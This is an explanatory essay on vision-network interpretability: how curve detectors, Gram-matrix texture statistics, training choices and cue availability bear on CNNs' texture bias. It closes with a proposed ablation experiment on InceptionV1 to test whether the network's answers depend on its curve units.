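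Texture synthesis discards positions deliberately. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, generated new samples of a texture from its Gram matrices, the same statistics that style transfer uses. Let $F$ have one row for each unit in a layer and one column for each position, so that $F_{kp}$ is the activation of unit $k$ at position $p$. The Gram matrix is

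$$G=FF^{\mathsf T},\qquad G_{kl}=\sum_p F_{kp}F_{lp}.$$

Shuffling the positions reorders the columns of $F$, which is the same as multiplying $F$ by a permutation matrix $P$. Because $PP^{\mathsf T}$ is the identity matrix,

$$(FP)(FP)^{\mathsf T}=FPP^{\mathsf T}F^{\mathsf T}=FF^{\mathsf T}.$$

The Gram matrix stays the same. In the four-position example, the circle and the star both have a Gram matrix with 1 for each unit paired with itself and 0 for every other pair.

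To tell the two pictures apart, we would have to compare responses at different positions. *Dynamic Texture Synthesis by Incorporating Long-range Spatial and Temporal Correlations* (2021) does this with shifted Gram matrices, which compare each response with those of its neighbours. One such statistic is

$$G^{\Delta}_{kl}=\sum_p a_k(p)\,a_l(p+\Delta).$$

If $\Delta$ is one step to the right, the value for the top-left and top-right arcs is 1 in the circle and 0 in the star, but the ordinary Gram matrix doesn't include this value.

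Gatys and colleagues ran a photograph of a texture through VGG-19 and recorded the Gram matrices at several layers. They then adjusted an image of random noise until its matrices matched. Matching only the first layer gave little structure, but matching every layer up to the fourth pooling step gave textures that were almost indistinguishable from the originals. When the source was an ordinary picture rather than a texture, the result kept local fragments of the picture but lost their overall arrangement.

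Curve detectors can contribute to these statistics like any other unit. For example, one bottle might excite a curve unit at two positions, while a picture of ten smaller bottles might excite it at twenty. The unit's average would be ten times as high for the second picture, and a classifier could use that average as evidence of a bottle texture, even though the unit still detects curves.

Mathematically, curve detectors can play this role, but the claim that InceptionV1 uses them this way is an inference. Gatys and colleagues worked with VGG-19 and didn't measure what individual units contributed. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in VGG-19 as well.

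A network doesn't need curve detectors to capture texture statistics. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reports synthesizing high-quality textures with a single layer of untrained filters. Gatys and colleagues had found that synthesis failed when they gave the whole VGG network random weights, so training seems to matter in a deep network but isn't essential for every texture model.

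Gatys and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to name ImageNet objects from the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.7% of pictures, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Geirhos and colleagues cite this as a sign that textures may be enough to solve ImageNet. The result shows that a classifier can do almost as well without information about where the units in that layer responded. But based on the network's filter sizes, a unit at the centre of the layer's map can receive input from the whole image, and a unit at a corner can receive input from about two thirds of the image's width and height. Some of these units may already have detected an arrangement of parts, so the Gram matrix of a late layer can contain much more than texture.

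The sum can also keep some information about position. In one synthesised texture, a yellow box appeared near the bottom left corner, as it had in the source picture. The researchers found that some VGG units respond strongly only along the edges of their maps, perhaps because the network pads its inputs with zeros. A feature that occurs where such a unit responds must be near the border.

### Fragments and whole objects

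The curve detectors in 3b prefer curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. A quarter of a circle with that radius is about 94 pixels long, so if a cat's outline measured 500 pixels, one detector would cover less than a fifth of it. Many animals have a curve of that size somewhere along the back, head or belly.

Units in later layers can receive input from much more of the image. The table gives the maximum width of their receptive fields, calculated from the filter sizes in the published design.

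| Layer | Distance between neighbouring positions, in pixels | Maximum width of receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3a | 8 | 59 |
| 3b | 8 | 91 |
| 4a | 16 | 171 |
| 4b | 16 | 235 |
| 4c | 16 | 299 |
| 5b | 32 | 715 |

These widths are upper limits, and some exceed the image's width of 224 pixels. Pixels near the edge of a field affect the unit through fewer connections than pixels near its centre, so they will usually have less influence.

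Curve detectors can't identify a cat by its outline on their own because each one responds to only a small part of the image. Later layers could combine these fragments, so the detectors' small receptive fields don't explain why those layers also fail to identify the cat by its outline. The unit in 4c that detects windows above wheels shows that later layers sometimes combine parts over a large region.

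Fragments of a cat's outline may be much harder to combine than fragments of a car's. A sitting cat and a stretching cat have quite different outlines, but a small patch of fur looks similar in both. A unit that detected a cat's whole outline would need the fragments in particular places, so the network might need many such units to cover all the poses. This is an inference, but it fits Baker and colleagues' finding that shape mattered more for man-made objects than for animals.

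Synthesised textures can also contain fragments large enough to excite curve detectors. Receptive fields at VGG-19's fourth pooling layer are 124 pixels wide, compared with at most 91 for units in GoogLeNet's layer 3b. A texture that matches the statistics at that VGG-19 layer may therefore reproduce curved wrinkles or folds as well as fine grain. GoogLeNet's curve detectors could then respond to both the elephant's wrinkles and the cat's outline, and their activity would support both answers. Researchers could test this by recording the curve detectors' responses to the conflict pictures.

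### What later units use curves for

Later units may use curve detectors to detect surfaces as well as outlines. Curve detectors respond slightly more strongly to curves with short perpendicular lines. This is called combing, and it may help the network detect fur. But that is only one of several explanations for combing, and nobody has traced its effect through to a class score.

The evidence from the dog-head circuits is stronger. Their weights show that head detectors combine fur with eyes and a snout. A head detector can therefore depend on the arrangement of parts and still respond less when the fur is missing.

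This complicates the weighting example, in which elephant texture left the cat's shape evidence unchanged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head detector adds 1 each for eyes, snout and fur, then subtracts 1. It outputs 2 for an ordinary head, but only 1 if elephant skin replaces the fur. If GoogLeNet works in a similar way, the elephant skin in a conflict picture both adds evidence for the elephant and weakens the response of units that would normally detect the shape of the cat's head.

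### Why training rewards surface detail

Many of ImageNet's hundred or so dog breeds are similar in shape. In 2019, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suggested that a network would have to use texture to tell such breeds apart.

*Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021) supports this idea. For pictures of dogs, it compares how often networks named the correct breed with how often they named any dog breed. As shape bias increased, accuracy on the exact breed fell more than accuracy on dogs in general. We would expect this if surface detail is especially useful for distinguishing breeds. But the training that raised the shape bias may have had other effects, so the comparison doesn't prove that dog breeds cause the texture bias.

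Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested the role of the labels by training networks on tasks that don't use them. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers to classify ImageNet. An AlexNet that had learned to recognise how far a picture had been rotated reached a shape bias of 47.0%, compared with 29.8% after ordinary training with labels. For ResNet-50, the figures were 32.3% and 21.9%. But a ResNet-50 that had learned to match altered versions of the same picture scored 14.4%. The labels therefore matter less than the dog-breed hypothesis might suggest, although the test doesn't fully remove the labels' influence, because the final layers still learned from them.

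The way researchers crop training pictures also affects how much a network relies on texture. Networks often train on random crops that cover anywhere from 8% to 100% of a picture, resized to the standard size. A square crop with 8% of the area is only about 63 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel picture. It can cut off most of an animal's outline and still contain plenty of fur. The table compares networks trained on random crops with networks trained on central crops. All figures are percentages.

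| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, central crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, central crops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 28.2 | 37.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| VGG-16 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 28.4 | 76.6 | 70.7 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1 | 27.9 | 80.3 | 77.3 |

Random crops increased the texture bias of every network tested, but also made each one more accurate on ImageNet. Someone who wants the highest accuracy therefore has a reason to use random crops, even though they favour texture. The experiment didn't include GoogLeNet, but it did include Inception-ResNet v2, a later network from the same family.

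Larger changes to the training pictures can reverse the preference for texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith distorted colours, added blur and noise, used larger crops, and trained a ResNet-50 for longer. Its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. The network's answers matched the shape in 38.3% of all conflict pictures, up from 11.7%, and the texture in 23.3%, down from 48.4%, so the higher shape bias didn't come only from worse texture recognition. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

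Burgert and colleagues found that, compared with networks for everyday photographs, networks for medical images depended more on colour and networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. This fits the view that the training task strongly affects which cues a network uses.

### Are textures easier to learn?

When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify conflict pictures by either shape or texture, both networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. This suggests that convolutional networks don't favor texture simply because it is easier to learn. The fairest comparison used large letters made of many copies of a smaller letter, so that the two cues differed only in size. AlexNet needed less data and less training to learn the large letters than the small ones.

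Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied what networks learn when two cues predict the label equally well. They made pictures of simple shapes with different colours and textures, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on versions in which two of these properties always agreed. After training, a probe could recover colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture. In each case, the property recovered better was the one that a probe could already recover more easily before training.

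Untrained networks can therefore have a head start on certain cues, but in these pictures it was on shape rather than texture. Simple geometric shapes are probably easier to detect than the outlines of animals in photographs. The experiment supports the idea that networks tend to use easy cues, but it doesn't show that texture is the easier cue in ImageNet.

Hermann and Lampinen also found that a network can rely more on an easy cue than on a more reliable one. They tested this with strings of 32 ones and zeros instead of pictures. The network could compute the easy cue with a weighted sum of the inputs, but the hard cue required combining them in a more complicated way. The network relied more on the easy cue even when it predicted the label only 80% of the time and the hard cue predicted it 90% of the time.

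Shah and colleagues (2020) found a more extreme case, described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). Their pictures combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck. Each half predicted the label perfectly, but the networks' answers depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the vehicle was replaced.

*Representation biases* (2025) reports that networks tend to learn simple features first, and that these features also dominate their activations. Training a network on the harder feature first narrowed the gap between the two features' shares of the activations, so the order of learning explains only part of that gap.

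Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues separate two properties of a cue that earlier work often mixed together. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. They trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and varied their sizes. The network relied more on the larger object, even when its colour was a less reliable guide to the label.

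They also analysed a simplified network mathematically. If cue $i$ has availability $a_i$ and predictivity

$$\rho_i=\frac12\left(1+\operatorname{erf}\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

then a network with ReLUs is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2>a_2^2\mu_2^2.$$

For example, a cue with $a=2$ and $\mu=1$ predicts the label 84% of the time, while a cue with $a=1$ and $\mu=1.5$ predicts it 93% of the time. The network is still more sensitive to the first cue, because $2^2\times1^2=4$ is greater than $1^2\times1.5^2=2.25$. The analysis finds no such difference in sensitivity in a linear network.

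The proof applies to very wide networks with two layers, and it relies on several approximations. The difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the researchers' measure, so the result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The experiments with ResNet-18 are better evidence that availability matters in practice.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues suggest that textures and backgrounds are highly available because they cover a large part of the picture. This could explain why networks prefer texture in photographs even though they can learn shape just as easily in other pictures. But they didn't measure how available fur and outlines are in ImageNet, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

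A cue's availability may also be hard to separate from its predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label increased. If fur indicates an animal's class more reliably, training may also make fur easier for the network to use.

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice of cues as a trade-off between two costs. One is the length of the rule that the network learns, and the other is the length of the corrections needed to recover the labels from that rule:

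$$L_{\text{total}}=L(\text{rule})+L(\text{labels}\mid\text{rule}).$$

Suppose a texture rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per picture to correct, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.3 bits per picture. The texture rule takes fewer bits in total below 4,500 pictures, and the shape rule takes fewer above that. Kasetty and colleagues found a similar transition from simple to complex features in networks trained on a partly artificial dataset.

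This example, with its invented numbers, assumes that shape predicts the labels better than texture does. BagNets classify most of ImageNet from small patches, so a rule based on global shape may predict ImageNet labels only slightly better. More training data would then do little to shift the network from texture to shape. This is an inference from the theory, and it also assumes that a texture rule is simpler to describe, which nobody has measured for ImageNet.

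### How the explanations fit together

The four explanations are compatible because they concern different steps in the same computation. When the network sees the cat with elephant texture, the curve detectors in 3b can respond to pieces of the cat's outline and perhaps also to the elephant's wrinkles. In later layers, a head detector may respond only weakly to the eyes and ears because there is no fur, while units for elephant skin respond across most of the picture. The network then averages these responses and multiplies them by weights learned from ordinary photographs.

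A last example with invented numbers shows how these steps can reinforce each other. Suppose a head unit has an activation of 3 at 4 of the 49 final positions, and a skin unit has an activation of 1 at 40 positions. Their averages are

$$\bar a_{\text{head}}=\frac{4\times3}{49}\approx0.24,\qquad \bar a_{\text{skin}}=\frac{40\times1}{49}\approx0.82.$$

If the last layer gives the head unit's average a weight of 1 for cat and the skin unit's average a weight of 1 for elephant, the elephant score is more than three times the cat score. This is because the skin covers a larger area, even though the head unit responds more strongly wherever it is active. If the elephant texture covered only 12 positions, the scores would be equal. Consistent with this, Doshi and colleagues found that networks gave more shape answers when the texture appeared only inside the object.

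The averages alone can therefore make the network prefer texture, even if the last layer doesn't give texture features larger weights. Larger weights would strengthen the preference. To measure how much each step contributes in GoogLeNet, researchers would need to record the final averages for the conflict pictures and multiply them by the weights for the two competing classes.

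## What can a feature tell us about a network's behaviour?

Multiplying GoogLeNet's final averaged activations by its class weights would show which late units favour elephant over cat, but not how much of that evidence came from the curve detectors in layer 3b, several layers earlier. To predict the network's answers from a description of those detectors, researchers have to establish five claims, each building on the one before.

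| Claim about the curve detectors | Test that would establish it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| They respond to curves | Change only the curve in a drawing and measure the response | Passed |
| They respond to curves and little else | Label photographs from the whole range of activation without seeing the activations | Partly passed, for one unit |
| Later units use them as a curve signal | Read the outgoing weights, predict the effect of an edit, and make the edit | The weights fit, but no edit reported |
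| The network's answers depend on them | Remove them and compare the damage with that from removing other units | No test found |
| The answers follow them when cues conflict | Weaken and strengthen them on conflict pictures, and count shape and texture answers | No test found |

The second claim is only partly supported, because labelled curves account for 55% of the activation of 3b:379, and labelling errors may or may not explain the rest. The evidence for the third is stronger than it appears in the table. Olah and colleagues list circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature among the features that take input from the curve detectors, and report that the weights match what is needed to detect those features. This is direct evidence, because a weight determines how one unit affects the next. But they give only examples of where the curve signal goes, and a fur detector could use the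 same signal.

A result high on the ladder is hard to interpret unless the lower claims also hold. Suppose that removing unit 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, made the network worse at recognising cats. We would know that the network's answers depended on the unit, but not whether they depended on its response to cat faces or to cat legs.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make similar distinctions and add one within the fourth claim, between causal relevance and causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, but knowing this doesn't reveal its causal role, which is the operation it performs. If removing the curve detectors made the network worse at recognising clocks, they might have helped it detect the round rim, or only helped it separate the clock from the wall.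 To find out which, researchers would have to predict what else should change. If the curve detectors supply the rim, removing them should make the circle detectors in 4a respond less to the clock, while units for colour contrast should hardly change.

### Two faulty inferences

A network can contain shape units without classifying by shape. InceptionV1 detects curves and assembles some of them into circles, but this alone doesn't show that it recognises objects by their shape. That conclusion also depends on the last two claims, which can be false even when a unit has a clear meaning.

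A unit can respond to a feature without the network needing that unit to detect it. Leavitt and Morcos give an example in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Radford and colleagues found a unit that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. When Donnelly and Roegiest later removed the unit, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before.

Neuroscientists drew a similar conclusion too early about cells that respond to faces. As Hu and colleagues recount, these cells first seemed to explain how the brain represents objects. Later experiments showed that stimulating or silencing face-selective regions affects the perception of faces, but researchers still didn't know what the regions computed or how other regions used the result.

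The opposite mistake is to conclude from a network's texture-biased decisions that it has no shape units. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues complain that readers took nuanced papers this way. They say they often encounter the belief that networks understand only texture, though they call this impression anecdotal. Jiang and colleagues also wrote in 2026 that a preference for texture doesn't imply that shape information is absent.

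To show that shape has no influence on the answer, researchers would need a much stronger result. For every class $m$, the score would have to stay the same when the shape changed and the texture didn't:

$$s_m(\text{cat shape, elephant texture})=s_m(\text{car shape, elephant texture}).$$

Even this would show only that the shape didn't affect the output. Units in 3b could still respond differently to the two outlines, and later layers could discard the difference.

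The circuits researchers also contributed to the confusion. Olah's 2020 tutorial lists the paper by Geirhos and colleagues among sceptical work about units that seem to track meaningful properties, but the paper's main result concerns the last claim on the ladder and is compatible with all the others.

### Can small claims add up to large ones?

Olah and colleagues chose to study small circuits and accept narrower claims because it is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, or even to decide which statements are worth testing. A clear test can show that a claim about a small circuit is false. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change, and if the circuit is small enough, they can work out the prediction mathematically.

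Olah and colleagues hope that larger claims about networks can be built from smaller claims about circuits. If so, circuits would provide a foundation for studying whole networks. "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" compares this work to early microscopy, when the discovery of cells changed biology even though it was a qualitative result.

In principle, it must be possible to explain a network's behaviour by building up from its circuits, because the weights and the image fully determine its answer. But human descriptions of circuits are only approximate, so a good description of each step doesn't guarantee a good description of how the network reaches its answer. There are seven Inception modules between 3b and the final average. If the description of each module captured 90% of what mattered, and the losses multiplied, the seven descriptions together would capture $0.9^7\approx48\%$.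 The 90% figure is invented, and real errors could cancel or grow.

Olah wrote in his tutorial that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network, proposed InceptionV1 as the obvious one to try, and asked how researchers would define success. Circuits are still a better starting point for understanding a network than isolated features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that feature analysis describes activations in isolation, while many behaviours arise from components that interact across layers.

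### What the critics ask for

Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research relies too much on intuition and attractive pictures. One of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a decision. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, many methods still produced almost the same map. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. They looked convincing because edges look important to people, whatever the network has learned.

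Leavitt and Morcos include *Zoom In* among the works whose claims rest only on visualisations or qualitative properties. This is too harsh on the curve detector research, which also draws on the rotated photographs, the measured responses to drawings and the evidence from the weights. But Leavitt and Morcos are right that finding a unit reveals little about whether the network depends on it.

A hypothesis about feature-selective neurons can be improved in steps. The first version, that these neurons are the foundation of a network's function, is too vague to be proved wrong. The second, that such neurons exist, could be proved wrong but explains little. A better version predicts that removing them lowers the network's accuracy.

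The strongest claim about a feature is that networks need single units that are selective for it. If this is true of curves, removing a curve-selective unit should lower accuracy on pictures that contain curves, such as round objects, and the loss should be larger for more selective units. If networks rely more on curve signals spread across many units, removing a direction that combines those units should lower accuracy more than removing single units.

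This would be a good test of the fourth claim, but it can't establish the fifth. Images of a single bottle and of a heap of bottles both contain round objects. If removing the curve detectors lowered accuracy on both, the network might be using curves to recognise the single bottle by its shape and the heap by its texture.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies Leavitt and Morcos's standard to more recent work. It finds that causal and mechanistic studies come closer to the standard, and that their hypotheses range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. For a claim to help correct a model, the paper requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions, and clear criteria for success or failure.

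For the curve detectors, the causal unit could be one of the ten known units, one of Gorton's features or the continuous structure that Fel and colleagues describe, so a prediction about "the curve detectors" has to specify which of these the experiment will remove.

### Predicting behaviour from features and weights

Recent studies have tried to meet these demands in newer vision models. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) tried to predict from a model's weights which features it needs to recognise a class. They studied vision transformers, including one from CLIP and one from the DINO family.

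They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model's computation using a small number of active features at a time. Each feature $s$ writes a pattern $D_{s,l}$ to each later layer $l$, and each feature $t$ looks for a pattern $E_t$. The connection between the two features is

$$w_{s\to t}=\Big(\sum_l D_{s,l}\Big)\cdot E_t,$$

where the sum covers the layers between them. Chen and colleagues then multiplied this weight by the probability that both features are active at once:

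$$\hat w_{s\to t}=P(a_s>0\text{ and }a_t>0)\,w_{s\to t}.$$

For each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, the researchers replaced each of the ten highest-ranked features with its average value. The table shows the percentage of pictures each model then classified correctly.

| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Transformer trained on class labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60 | 76 | 70 |
| Random features | 66 | 73 | 66 |
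| Top ten by weight alone | 48 | 67 | 60 |
| Top ten by joint activity alone | 50 | 72 | 62 |
| Top ten by weight and joint activity | 22 | 62 | 44 |

The combined ranking identified important features much better than either part did alone. A large weight has no effect if the two features are never active together, so the curve detectors' outgoing weights alone may be a misleading measure of their importance. Conflict pictures may pose their own problem, because features that are often active together in photographs may not be active together in a picture of a cat with elephant skin.

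However, the method predicts which features matter but not which answer the model will give. Small differences in the table may also mean little, since replacing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 percentage points.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) made a similar comparison in ResNets, which are closer to GoogLeNet. Removing the units in a circuit for a visual concept reduced the model's output scores by 8.67%, compared with 2.35% for random units and 1.74% for units outside the circuit. The units in the circuits therefore mattered more than random ones, but the effect was modest.

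*FailSAE* (2026) uses the features of a sparse autoencoder to predict whether CLIP will make a mistake on a picture, and what type. It was right 88.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 76.3% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 73.0% on ImageNet. When it only had to separate mistakes from correct answers on ImageNet, it gave a randomly chosen mistake a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer 81.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

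The method makes predictions about individual pictures, but it trains its features and predictor on examples of failure, so it learns which activations accompany mistakes. As with a probe, accurate predictions don't show that those features cause the mistakes.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP's activations for a picture of a blue jay. A classifier trained on those activations then changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. A good description of a feature should predict specific, sensible changes like this one. Their evidence consists of selected examples, so we don't know how often such predictions would succeed.

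Researchers can also predict a model's behaviour without looking inside it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that guesses which property of an image a model relies on, then generates pictures with and without that property and checks whether the model's scores differ as predicted. The system found, for instance, that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds.

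The system was evaluated on 130 models, each built to rely on a known property, such as an object's colour or setting. Interpretability researchers could use similar models to check whether features and weights reveal that reliance. Behavioural tests of texture bias already give reasonable predictions for pictures whose shape and texture conflict. A description of the curve detectors would have to add to those predictions, for example by identifying which of these pictures the network will classify by shape.

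### An experiment to decide the matter

To test the last two claims, researchers could remove the curve detectors from InceptionV1 and, separately, a comparable group of texture units such as the oriented fur detectors in 3b. They should use the trained copy that the OpenAI researchers traced, and first confirm that it favours texture on the unaltered conflict pictures. They should keep only pictures whose source photographs it classifies correctly, as Geirhos and colleagues did for the networks they tested.

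The two groups should have similar influence on the next layer as well as similar activity. One way to match them is to choose groups $U$ with nearly equal values of

$$M(U)=\sum_{k\in U}\mathbb{E}[a_k]\sum_j|w_{jk}|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}[a_k]$ is the average activation of unit $k$ and $w_{jk}$ are its weights to units in the next layer. Several random groups with the same value would show how much damage any removal of that size causes.

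The networks would then classify intact photographs, silhouettes, conflict pictures and plain textures. Accuracy on intact photographs might hardly change, so researchers should record the class scores as well as the answers. They should also try strengthening the curve responses. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) suppressed face-responsive units to test whether the model needed them, and found that driving 15% of these units made the model report a face for nearly all pictures.

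I inferred different predictions from the explanations in the previous section. The table combines two of the explanations because averaging loses an arrangement only if no earlier unit has detected it.

| Explanation | Silhouettes, curves removed | Conflict pictures, curves removed | Conflict pictures, curves strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture outweighs shape | Accuracy falls sharply | Fewer shape answers, as many texture answers or more | More shape answers |
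| Later layers lose the arrangement of the contours | Accuracy falls, with a similar fall for silhouettes whose parts are rearranged | Slightly fewer shape answers | Little change |
| Later units also use curves to recognise textures | Accuracy falls moderately | Fewer shape answers and fewer texture answers | More of both, or no clear change |

Removing the texture units provides another test. If texture simply outweighs shape, the network should then classify some conflict pictures by shape instead of texture, and its classification of silhouettes should hardly change. If head detectors also need fur to respond strongly, the network should become worse at recognising intact animals, and fewer conflict pictures should switch to the shape's category.

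A single number can summarise whether the two groups do different jobs. Let $d$ be the fall in accuracy after removing the curve units ($C$) or texture units ($T$), measured on silhouettes or plain textures:

$$I=(d_{C,\text{silhouette}}-d_{T,\text{silhouette}})-(d_{C,\text{texture}}-d_{T,\text{texture}}).$$

Suppose removing the curve units lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on silhouettes and 10 on textures, while removing the texture units lowers it by 5 and 25. Then $I=(30-5)-(10-25)=40$. If removing the curve units lowered accuracy by another 10 points on both kinds of picture, $I$ would still be 40. A positive value therefore can't come only from one removal being more harmful overall.

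The existing picture sets are too small to detect subtle effects. With 160 silhouettes, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and with 48 textures it is about 7. Comparing the same pictures before and after the removal would help, but researchers should still make more silhouettes and textures. They should also decide in advance how large a change would support each explanation.

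### Pitfalls of removing the curve detectors

If removing the ten known units changed nothing, other units might be supplying the same information. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that shows how to test for this. When researchers briefly silenced the movement-planning area in one half of the brain, the other half could restore its activity. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity didn't recover by the end of the planning period.

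For InceptionV1, the equivalent would be to remove the ten units, then the other curve features, then both together. This is easier because no connections bypass 3b. Later layers could still rebuild curves from the lines and boundaries that remain in 3b, so researchers should check whether the circle detectors in 4a still respond to drawn circles. If they do, the removal has failed, and unchanged answers would be little evidence of whether the network needs curves.

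To remove a feature that spans several units, researchers can subtract it from the layer's activations. In the notation for sparse autoencoders used earlier, setting feature $i$ to zero and leaving everything else unchanged gives

$$x'=x-f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Stevens and colleagues edit features this way. The method preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which could include part of the curve signal. It can also make some activations negative, which the ReLU in 3b never does. The later layers would then receive inputs unlike those in training, and could fail for that reason alone.

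Setting a single curve unit to zero is less strange than setting the whole family to zero. Unit 3b:379 already outputs zero about 89% of the time, but a picture with clear outlines would rarely make every curve unit output zero. Researchers could instead replace the curve units' activation maps with maps from another photograph. Each unit would then have ordinary values, but they would no longer match the picture.

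Even with ordinary values, a sudden removal can disrupt parts of the network that don't normally rely on curves. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which sing badly as soon as researchers silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. Briefly retraining InceptionV1 after the removal would show whether it can recover too. A full recovery would mean the network can work as well without the units, but it could still have been using them before the removal.

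Polysemantic units are a bigger problem for the texture group than for the curve group. Many units in 3b respond partly to fur and partly to body parts or boundaries, so removing them could damage shape information as well. Researchers should therefore test every candidate unit on silhouettes and plain textures first, and repeat the experiment with features from a sparse autoencoder.

The conflict pictures also mix cues, because their textures contain small contours and, as Burgert and colleagues point out, colour. If removing the curve detectors led to fewer texture answers, the network might have been using the curves of bottles or clocks copied into the picture. Researchers should therefore report the results for fur and skin separately from those for heaps of objects. Fewer texture answers for heaps alone would mean that the network uses the curve detectors to recognise the objects in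 them, while fewer for fur would support the idea that the detectors also help the network detect surfaces.
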